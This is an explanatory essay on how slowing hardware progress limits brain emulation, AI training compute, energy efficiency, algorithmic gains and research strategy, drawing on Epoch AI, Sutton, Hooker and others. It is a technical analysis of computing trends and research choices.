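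With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one second of brain time takes 10,000 rounds in a row. Running in real time leaves 100 microseconds for each round, including the messages between machines. A 5 GHz core completes 500,000 cycles in that time, so real-time emulation doesn't need faster processors than today's. Running faster than real time is harder:

| Speed | Time per round | Cycles at 5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
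| Real time | 100 microseconds | 500,000 |
| 10 times faster | 10 microseconds | 50,000 |
| 100 times faster | 1 microsecond | 5,000 |
| 10,000 times faster | 10 nanoseconds | 50 |

*Constructive community race* (2025), which compares simulators of spiking networks, gives a latency of about 0.5 microseconds for a modern connection between machines and 5 microseconds for an older one. If every round needs one message, even the modern connection limits the simulation to 200 times real time, however fast the arithmetic is. GPUs add a further delay because simulators typically start several calculations per round, and each start took at least 2.5 microseconds on one NVIDIA system. Three starts per round would limit the speed to about 13 times real time.

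Programmers can raise these limits somewhat. Signals take time to travel between neurons. If the shortest delay in a model is 1 millisecond, the machines can compute ten rounds before they must exchange spikes, which would raise the cap from 200 to 2,000 times real time. But at 10,000 times real time, a round is shorter than a single access to main memory, and light travels only three metres during a round.

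Simulating more biological detail doesn't always require shorter time steps. Between levels 5 and 8, the amount of computation grows 100,000-fold but the number of steps stays the same, so more processors could in principle handle all the extra work. That stops being true at level 9, where each step must finish within a microsecond for the simulation to run in real time. At level 10, simulating one second of brain activity would take about 32 years even if each step took only a microsecond.

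### A larger brain or a faster one

If a machine can simulate a mouse brain in real time, a thousand times as many processors could simulate a thousand times as many neurons at nearly the same speed, as long as the connections between machines are fast enough. This is Gustafson's case. Using the extra processors to run the same mouse brain a thousand times faster is Amdahl's case, and the 10,000 rounds limit the speedup. Brain emulation therefore keeps gaining from parallel hardware while researchers are adding neurons, adding detail or catching up with real time, but it stops gaining when they try to go far beyond real time.

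Both kinds of growth appear in the record. The first four rows below come from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey. Detailed models divide a neuron into compartments, short pieces that each have their own voltage.

| Year | Neurons | Detail | Hardware | Time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 244,000 | 16 large cells with 4,500 compartments each | 128 processors | 75 minutes |
| 2005 | 100 billion | Simple neurons | 27 processors | 50 days |
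| 2006 | 22 million | 6 compartments each | Blue Gene supercomputer | 99 minutes |
| 2007 | 8 million | Simple neurons | 4,096 processors | 10 seconds |
| 2025 | Nearly 10 million | Hundreds of compartments each | Fugaku, 7.6 million cores | Up to 32 seconds |

The 2005 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but it was no use as an emulation. The machines couldn't have stored all the connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them.

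The last row is a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 26 billion connections (synapses) between neurons in 86 regions. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo built it with the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, and describes the work in *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The model has half as many neurons as the 2006 simulation but more than ten times as many compartments, and it runs about 190 times faster. At the growth rates in the SPEC record, single processors became perhaps ten times faster in those years, so most of the gain must have come from parallel hardware and better software.

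Another speed-up of that size would be harder to get. If the run used every core, each core handled little more than one neuron. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments and about 2,600 synapses, so researchers could divide it among several cores. But neighbouring compartments exchange current, so those cores would have to exchange data at every step. Latency was probably not the main limit yet. If each step simulated 0.1 milliseconds, it would have taken about 3.2 milliseconds to run, thousands of times longer than a modern network's delay.

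Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told the news site GeekWire that slowdowns in the thousands are common for such detailed models, even much smaller ones. He said a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. That is 600 times as many neurons, so if the running time grew in proportion, one second of the monkey's brain activity would take more than five hours to simulate.

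Simulations have since become larger. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. That is nearly 4,000 times as many as in the mouse cortex and a tenth of the number Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for a human brain.

Arithmetic speed is no longer the main hardware problem in simulating mammalian brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent NVIDIA chip, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. The model therefore must be spread over four to seven chips, and the links between them become a bottleneck. Neuromorphic chips, which put memory next to the circuits that compute, are one attempt to avoid this bottleneck.

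### Scans and missing data

Emulating a brain requires a model of that brain as well as a fast simulator. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem of building the model into scanning, which maps how a particular brain is wired, and "functionalization", which finds the rules by which neurons compute and change.

To scan a brain, researchers usually preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. Complete wiring diagrams exist for a roundworm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and people have fully checked only about 2% of its neurons. A similar mapped piece of human brain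 is roughly a millionth of the whole, and people have checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping 100 billion human neurons would still cost $10 trillion. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) before compression. Zanichelli and colleagues expect AI to reduce the cost further, and cite a preprint that reports an 84-fold speedup in checking.

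Finding the rules may be harder. A wiring diagram made with an electron microscope shows where the synapses are but not which molecules they contain, and those molecules help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can try to infer this by recording living brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal simultaneously. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1%. Many sets of parameter values could also produce the same recorded activity, so experimenters have to stimulate particular neurons and measure how others respond to choose between them.

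The roundworm is good evidence that brain simulation isn't limited by computing power. Its wiring has been public since 1986, and any laptop can simulate 300 simple neurons, yet models so far reproduce only some of its behaviours. The mouse cortex model has similar gaps. It leaves out learning and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov stressed that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

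Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff might speed it up considerably. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts such a simulation a few decades away. Computing power would not have to grow much faster than it does now to be sufficient by then, at least for the simpler models.

### Does the brain show that slow parts are enough?

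The brain may be evidence about which kinds of computation can produce intelligence, even if nobody ever emulates one. In a 2022 online exchange about this question, one participant gave limits on computing as a main reason for worrying less about AI than others did. The participant argued that Dennard scaling had ended and Moore's law was slowing, so more money would mostly buy more processors, and Amdahl's law limits what those can achieve. On this argument, the slowdown matters a great deal unless one already expects methods that are easy to split across processors to be enough for human-level AI.

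Another participant replied that brains are far more parallel than any processor, yet they are intelligent. If anything, computers have the advantage, because a serial machine can run a parallel algorithm by doing its parts in turn, while running a serial algorithm on parallel hardware is often very inefficient.

The reply is right that the brain needs few serial steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people do complex tasks, such as recognising an object, in a few hundred milliseconds. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so the brain must do these tasks in fewer than about a hundred serial steps. A language model that produces a token every 20 milliseconds, as in Erdil's estimate, performs about 10,000 serial matrix products per second. A matrix product isn't equivalent to a neuron's response, but today's machines don't seem to lack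 serial steps compared with the brain.

Parallel algorithms can in principle be run one step at a time, but this is of little practical use here. The 2005 simulation did this with 27 processors and needed 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Matching the brain takes a great deal of parallel hardware, so the brain's example gives no reason for optimism if parallel hardware stops improving too.

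One of the first participant's two answers was that emulating a brain cell by cell is about the most serial task imaginable. The numbers don't support this. At level 5, each second of brain time takes 10,000 successive rounds, but each round contains about 10¹⁸ operations, most of which can run side by side. The rounds become a serious obstacle only when the emulation runs much faster than real time. They also come from copying the brain's physics in small steps, so an AI that used the brain's methods without imitating its cells wouldn't need most of them. The second participant agreed that emulation was unlikely.

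The other answer was that a working brain is like a trained network in use, and that its training was evolution, which was very serial. This is the stronger objection, because the brain shows that a parallel design for intelligence exists, but not that anyone can find one without a long serial search.

The second participant countered that people also learn throughout life, on the same slow and parallel hardware. Whatever evolution passes on has to fit into the genome, whose roughly 3 billion letters hold less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to list 10¹⁵ connections, so growth and experience must determine most of the wiring. But even a short description can be extremely hard to find, as the search through all programs shows, so the genome's size limits how much evolution found without limiting how long it had to look. The first participant made a similar point.

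Learning during a lifetime also takes a long series of steps that must happen in order. Over 20 years, a neuron that fires a hundred times a second fires about 63 billion times. In the worst case, each of these steps would have to build on the one before. An AI that needed the same number of steps would take about a week at 9 microseconds per step, the minimum that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for a matrix product and its message, or 73 days at 100 microseconds. Processors that never get faster could therefore handle even the worst case, provided that the AI can get its experience at that speed.

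### Algorithms a brain could not run

All of this takes the brain as the standard, but computers may have better options. A participant in a separate discussion of the brain's efficiency suggested that some useful algorithms may require too many sequential steps for a brain to run.

A chip that has to compute the sine of a number within two clock cycles can do little except look up the result in an enormous table. With ten cycles, it can use the fact that the sine repeats, so a much smaller table is enough. With 200, it can calculate the answer from a formula and needs almost no table. If the brain is similarly short of time, it may use a large part of its neurons to compensate. A machine that can run more serial steps might then need less hardware than the brain for the same ability. It could also combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one for the parts of the computation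 that benefit most.

Another participant objected that counting steps and operations leaves out the energy needed to move data. A serial processor has to fetch data from a distance, while a parallel design can keep memory close to where it is used. The parallel version may therefore use less energy overall, even if it does more operations.

SAT solvers, which work through long chains of guesses and conflicts, are existing algorithms of this kind. A person working through a million of those cycles on paper, at one per second, would need more than eleven days without a break. It is not yet known whether similar algorithms would help with general intelligence. If they would, AI developers could run them on existing processors, which already complete far more steps per second than a neuron can.

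## What is left if parallel hardware slows too?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 graphics processor draws 700. Jacob Cannell expects energy to be the next limit on AI hardware. He describes the end of Moore's law as a series of barriers. After each one, only a narrower class of machines can keep improving.

| What stops improving | Machines that stall | Machines that can go on |
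|---|---|---|
| Speed without extra heat, as Dennard scaling ends | Serial processors | Parallel processors, such as GPUs |
| Energy per operation | GPUs and other chips that fetch data from a separate memory | Neuromorphic and in-memory chips, which compute where the data is |
| Size of components | All machines that erase information as they compute | Reversible and quantum computers |

Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A reversible computer would avoid this minimum by never erasing information, but so far only small laboratory circuits of this kind exist. Quantum computers are expected to give large speed-ups, but only for some problems.

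If energy per operation stopped improving, a laboratory could partly compensate by buying more chips and electricity, although it still couldn't buy a much faster core. Budgets and power grids would then set the limit.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Since 2018, the computation used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Epoch AI attributes this growth to larger groups of chips, longer training runs and more powerful chips. These factors multiply, so the shares below are shares of the logarithm of total growth. The yearly factors assume that the total grows by a factor of 4.5 each year.

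| Source of growth | Share | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | about 40% | 1.8 |
| Longer runs | about 33% | 1.65 |
| Better chips | about 27% | 1.5 |

The split is rough. Epoch AI puts the share due to more chips at 40% if it counts the ten largest models at any time, and at 48% if it counts only the top five. The share due to longer runs comes from a separate analysis, and the share due to better chips is the remainder.

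Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum. During a very long run, chips and training methods improve so much that a competitor who started later could catch up. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.5. Epoch AI expects that this could slow compute growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

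The computing power behind the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the world's stock of NVIDIA computing power by about 2.3, so the largest runs can't grow much faster without taking an ever larger share of all chips. Supply is still rising quickly, though, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

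Better chips account for part of that growth, and without them every extra operation would need extra power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware has become roughly 40% more efficient each year. Suppose a developer with a one-gigawatt data centre wants to multiply its computing power by 2.4 every year for five years. It will need about 15 gigawatts if efficiency keeps improving at that rate, and about 80 if efficiency stops improving. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but very large sites take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time for Meta's Hyperion, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, at four to five years.

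If energy efficiency stalls, cheaper chips would still let the number of chips grow faster than spending for a while. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compares the H100's price of about $30,000 with about $3,000 for the electricity it uses in five years. If chips became ten times cheaper but no more energy-efficient, the combined cost would fall from $33,000 to $6,000. Even if chips were free, the electricity would still cost $3,000, an eleventh of the original total. The number of chips could therefore eventually grow only as fast as spending.

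### How far energy per operation can fall

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much room conventional chips have left. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per wire × voltage².

They set a plausible range for each quantity in a chip at the limit. For example, a 4-bit operation might need 30 to 3,000 switches, and the voltage might be 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the estimated limit is about 200 times higher. The uncertainty is about a factor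 of five either way, which puts the possible improvement between roughly 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

At the rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would use up the remaining 200-fold gain in energy efficiency about 16 years after the H100's 2022 release, in the late 2030s. Progress would probably slow well before then, because part of that gain depends on much lower voltages, which leakage makes hard to reach.

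The estimate leaves out analogue, in-memory and reversible machines, so it covers the kind of chip that Cannell expects to stall. It suggests that the energy barrier is real but still some way off.

### Chips that keep the data in place

Much of the energy that a chip uses goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues list typical costs in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
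|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 |

Reading a 16-bit weight from main memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes 0.3. If the chip reads the weight to produce one token for one user, reading takes more than 99% of this energy. If it uses the same weight for 1,000 examples in a training batch, reading takes only 0.08 picojoules per example. Keeping data in place can thus save a lot of energy when a model writes a single chain of thought, but much less in training. An H100 at full load uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, or 1.4 for a multiplication and an addition, so a chip that used energy only for this arithmetic would be only about five times as efficient.

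Analogue in-memory chips take this idea furthest. A grid of memory cells stores a matrix of weights as conductances. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, each cell passes a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the wires, so the grid computes a whole matrix product without moving the weights. But the currents are noisy, and converting them back into digital numbers takes energy. Rewriting the cells is also slow in many designs, so these chips suit trained networks better than networks still in training.

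IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, is digital and spreads its memory among 256 cores. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's V100, a graphics processor made with comparable technology. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole chips. They produced a token in under a millisecond, about 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient GPU in the test, and were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU. Both ratios would be smaller if NorthPole's speed were compared with that of the fastest GPU and its energy efficiency with that of the most efficient one. The model was also small, and a model with a trillion weights would need more than 5,000 chips at the same number of weights per chip. NorthPole also doesn't train networks.

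Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons more closely, and their units work mainly when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about five times the H100's rated figure. But the test network processed random noise, with nine tenths of its connections removed and only about a tenth of its units active at a time. The result shows how efficient the machine can be when activity is sparse, but it doesn't show how well the machine performs useful tasks.

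Some language models suit such chips. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted one with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, using a recurrent layer instead of attention. In preliminary results, it reached up to three times the throughput of a transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy. Recurrent networks, simulations of spiking neurons and long chains of thought are the best candidates for this hardware. Nobody has yet shown a comparable advantage over GPUs for training in large batches.

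### Earlier predictions of headroom and stagnation

Optimists and pessimists have both made hardware forecasts that are now old enough to check. In a 2021 online discussion, one participant argued that chips could still improve a lot. Transistor density had doubled every two and a half years for half a century, and an industry roadmap projected about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, roughly 20 times the density of GPUs at the time. After that, chipmakers could stack transistors in layers. A wealthy buyer might also spend $10 billion on a single system.

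Transistor density has grown more slowly than the roadmap projected. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, and NVIDIA's Blackwell, sold since late 2024, has about 130 million. Even if density doubled twice more by 2028, it would reach only about half the projected figure. The optimist was right about the headroom for AI as a whole, but mainly because buyers spent more than $10 billion.

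A critic in the same discussion replied that energy already limited GPUs, and gave a 65% chance of a tenfold improvement in operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold one. From the A100 of 2020 to Blackwell, 16-bit operations per joule rose only about 2.7 times. But Blackwell can do four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, so the tenfold improvement has already happened if lower precision counts. Chip makers can't keep lowering precision for long, because 4-bit numbers have few bits left to remove.

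Soon after GPT-4 appeared, a writer who signs as Brian predicted in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* that the methods behind recent progress would largely stagnate within ten years. On hardware, Brian argued that the largest gains can happen only once. Developers had already moved from ordinary processors to GPUs and specialised chips, and had replaced automatically generated code with hand-tuned instructions. Further growth would require more hardware, and training a model with 10 trillion weights would cost about $30 billion. Brian put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 below 5% and advised economists to assume AI would stay close to its abilities at the time.

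Progress since then has gone against that advice. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the leading model of September 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Brian was right that specialisation gives a one-time gain, but he underestimated how much companies would pay. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The ten-year limit does not expire until 2033.

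Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* gave another pessimistic scenario, in which memory bandwidth kept growing at its past rate. Training computation could then grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which might delay GPT-5 until 2040. OpenAI instead released GPT-5 in August 2025. Stacked memory raised the bandwidth of a single NVIDIA chip about fourfold between the A100 and Blackwell, and spreading a run over more chips also adds memory connections.

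### Forecasts for the years after 2028

More recent forecasts put less weight on physics and more on money. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov compared the largest training systems every two years:

| Year | System | Cost | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
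| 2028 | Projected | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026. Continuing the trend to 2030 would require a system costing about $770 billion, which Nesov considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending then stopped growing, only falling prices would add computation, at about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

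Commenters questioned the 2050 date. One estimated growth of 1.56 times a year from chip supply and improvements in chip design, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Lower profit margins for chip makers could bring it forward by nearly three years, but only once. However, if chip sales stopped growing, research into better chips would probably slow too, and even an estimate of 1.4 times a year could be too high.

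Nesov also expects developers to run short of text. Training a sparse network with 5 × 10²⁸ operations would ideally take 1,400 trillion tokens. With 100 trillion usable tokens, developers would have to train on each one 14 times, and repetition helps less after about five. Growth in computation after 2028 might therefore improve models less than the same growth did before.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth would do to AI abilities. They used the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training computation *C* times the quality of algorithms *A*, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which use computation *E*. If *g*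 stands for a yearly growth rate, the long-run result is

*g*(horizon) = *γ* × (*g*(*C*) + *r* × *g*(*E*)),

where *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to computation and *r* how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If both kinds of computation grow half as fast, so does the horizon.

OpenAI's spending plans imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, the model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It projects a seven-year delay for 80% reliability on those tasks. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the compute growth they need falls in the slow period.

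The forecast depends on *γ* staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models vary in size but hardly at all in training method. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each model family and benchmark, though the largest models fell slightly below the line. The forecast also treats computation as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a rapid takeoff in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more hardware.

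The projected dates already look too late. METR put the time horizon of the best model it tested in spring 2026 at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, the rate Whitfill and colleagues used, it would reach a working month of 167 hours by about spring 2028, and recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Slower growth in computing power may still slow progress, but how much is uncertain.

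### Can better algorithms take over?

By common estimates, the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of these estimates. If this improvement didn't depend on hardware, a developer with constant computing power would still progress as if that power roughly tripled or quadrupled every year.

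*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supported that hope. It tested whether new algorithms made language models benefit more from each increase in computation and found the effect negligible. It estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold overall between 2012 and 2023.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came to a different conclusion by testing individual innovations. At small scale, the tested innovations combined reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Its reconstruction reached a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from switching from LSTMs to transformers, a factor of 352, and from better balancing model size and training text, a factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with the budget. With only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress might give no more than a factor of 20, less than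 the 32 that Moore's law would give over the same period.

If computation stopped growing, developers would keep the advantage they already have from transformers, but it would stop increasing. In the study's series of ever larger sparse transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while the advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. A slowdown would also make new ideas harder to find, because an improvement that matters at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

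This evidence has large gaps. The biggest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The study didn't test better training data, and its analysis ends in 2023, before most work on reasoning models. It cites an estimate that reasoning training improves models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, although such models cost more to run.

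*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as there is enough training computation to use them. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms that wouldn't improve AI until more computation was available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points to a milder possibility, in which the same innovation improves a large model more than a small one. In that case, a developer stuck at 10²⁸ operations would gain more from new ideas than one stuck at 10²², and might still gain a lot.

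The clearest progress without more hardware is in how efficiently models run. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In one recent year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so other improvements contributed a factor of about 1.8. But some of the cheaper models learned from the outputs of larger ones, and would improve less if the larger ones stopped improving. Better algorithms can probably replace part of the lost growth in hardware, but it would be risky to count on them for a three- or fourfold gain every year.

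### How the routes would fare

The table ranks the routes by how much they could still improve if the efficiency of conventional chips stalled. The order is a judgement, and the routes in the middle are close.

| | Route | What could still improve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained networks that reason, or that propose solutions to a checker | In-memory chips, shorter delays, better use of each attempt |
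| 2 | Training larger networks | More chips as spending grows, better algorithms and data |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | The same, plus more efficient use of experience |
| 4 | SAT solvers and alpha-beta search | Better algorithms, slow gains in serial speed |
| 5 | Brain emulation | Neuromorphic chips, for simple models of neurons |
| 6 | Evolution from scratch and program enumeration | Almost nothing |

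Trained networks come first because they waste the most energy on moving data, especially when they serve few users at once. Training larger networks would lose more of its current growth than any other route, since better chips and longer runs account for over half of that growth. That route would still be ahead of most alternatives, because money can buy more chips. Reinforcement learning comes next because each attempt also takes energy or time.

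The slowdown would do little harm to SAT solvers, because they never gained much from parallel hardware. They would fall behind neural networks more slowly than they do now, but only because neural networks would improve more slowly.

The energy limit restricts how detailed a brain emulation can be. Emulating one brain in real time with Sandberg and Bostrom's model of spiking neurons (10¹⁸ operations per second) would take about 700 kilowatts at the H100's efficiency and about 3.4 kilowatts at the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate. A model that includes the voltages and currents in each part of a neuron needs 10,000 times as much power, or 7 gigawatts today and about 34 megawatts at the limit. One that also tracks small molecules would need about 34 gigawatts even at the limit.

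Evolution from scratch is out of reach on conventional chips. At the same limit, the 10⁴¹ operations of Cotra's evolution anchor would use more energy than the world now consumes in half a million years. Program enumeration is also out of reach, because a 200-fold gain in efficiency would let the search cover programs less than eight bits longer.

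## What does the narrowing mean for research strategy?

Two essays draw nearly opposite advice from the history of computing. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and general methods can use it. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that scale best.

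Parallel operations have become much cheaper, but steps that must wait for earlier results have not. The argument assumes a single price for both, so the lesson now holds mainly for methods that can run many operations in parallel. It applies much better to learning in neural networks than to alpha-beta search.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, warns that an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this winning the hardware lottery. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change, in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with networks designed for images. Yet deep networks gained wide acceptance only about three decades later, largely because ordinary processors were bad at multiplying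 large matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Capsule networks may be a more recent example of an idea held back by hardware. Their designers wanted image recognition to cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts form a whole. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on accelerators tuned for matrix products. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about diffusion models for text, which researchers might neglect because chips are optimised for transformers.

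### How to tell a better idea from a luckier one

The success of neural networks fits both Sutton's essay and Hooker's, but the two differ over the methods that lost. On Sutton's view, most of those methods would have lost even on machines built for them, while on Hooker's, some would have won. Hooker concedes that this is hard to test, because nobody can rerun the history of a field with different chips.

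Comparing methods by operations instead of hours removes most of the advantage of fitting the hardware. Transformers still beat the classic LSTM on this measure, but they also benefit from the years that developers have spent tuning them. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of operations and the same tuning effort, at several scales. If the losing method improved as steeply as the winner, it probably lost because of hardware or neglect. If it levelled off, better hardware would not have made it competitive.

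The most direct way to test whether hardware is holding an approach back is to build a machine that suits it. Graphics cards happened to suit neural networks, and ideas from the 1980s won out. Japan's Fifth Generation project built machines for symbolic reasoning, which still failed to catch on, probably partly because of the project's software. So far, the evidence favours Sutton's view in the comparison of transformers with the classic LSTM, and Hooker's view of the decades before 2012.

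### Has AI research become less varied?

If hardware steers researchers towards a few methods, their papers should become more alike. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in 1.84 million papers from a large preprint archive. They picked out the AI papers and used a program to sort them into several hundred topics based on which words tend to occur together. They measured variety by how evenly the papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a combination of the two.

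The variety of AI research topics rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017, on the measures that count how many papers each topic attracts. Other ways of selecting and sorting the papers gave broadly the same result, though some showed a decline at the end. Topics typical of symbolic AI became less prominent, while computer vision and language grew.

Companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other fields. In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with company authors were less varied on every measure. A comparison of 188 organisations was less clear. Being a company was associated with lower variety in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five differed clearly from zero. After adjusting for the number of papers, Klinger and colleagues found some of the least varied research at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon,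 as well as at Google and Microsoft, so company priorities alone don't explain the narrowing.

These figures probably understate how much methods have converged. Researchers who apply the same kind of network to medical scans, traffic and poetry add topics without adding methods. The data also end in August 2020, before much of the field turned to language models.

### Four choices for a stalled method

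A researcher whose method gains little from parallel hardware can reformulate the method, make it a small serial part of a parallel system, build hardware for it, or drop it.

Reformulation makes sense when the long chain of steps comes from the algorithm and not from the problem. Two good signs are that consecutive steps combine into one that is no more complicated, as in a linear recurrence, or that a rough guess at all the steps quickly converges to the right answer, as in ParaRNN. The new version can be worth having even if it does much more work. If it needs 50 times as many operations but fully uses 10,000 processors, it runs 200 times faster, and a larger machine increases the speedup. Reformulation makes less sense if it removes the property people chose the method for.

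A method can stay serial if a larger system needs its answers but runs it only briefly, as when a symbolic checker tests a neural network's proposals. Suppose the network needs 100 seconds on one chip and the checker needs one second. With the network's work split across 100 chips, the whole job takes two seconds, and the checker accounts for half of that time. Adding more chips cannot bring the total below one second. Developers should therefore consider how much the serial part's share of the running time will grow on later machines, as well as its share today.

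Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and notes that it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A chip that takes three years to design and is used for three more has to stay ahead of ordinary processors for six years. When processors improved by 52% a year, that required a twelvefold advantage over those on sale when the design began. Serial speed now grows by about 9% a year, so a chip for programs that depend on it needs only a 1.7-fold advantage. The slowdown that hurts serial methods has therefore also made special chips for them less risky.

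A chip specialized for one method can't run at a much faster clock rate than other chips, so its advantage has to come from keeping data close to the arithmetic or from doing the work of many instructions in one circuit. The method also has to be stable and have enough users to cover the chip's cost. Researchers can try a design more cheaply on reconfigurable chips, though Hooker reports that programming them is slow and painful. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, partly because working software gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Neuromorphic chips are an obvious candidate for this early work.

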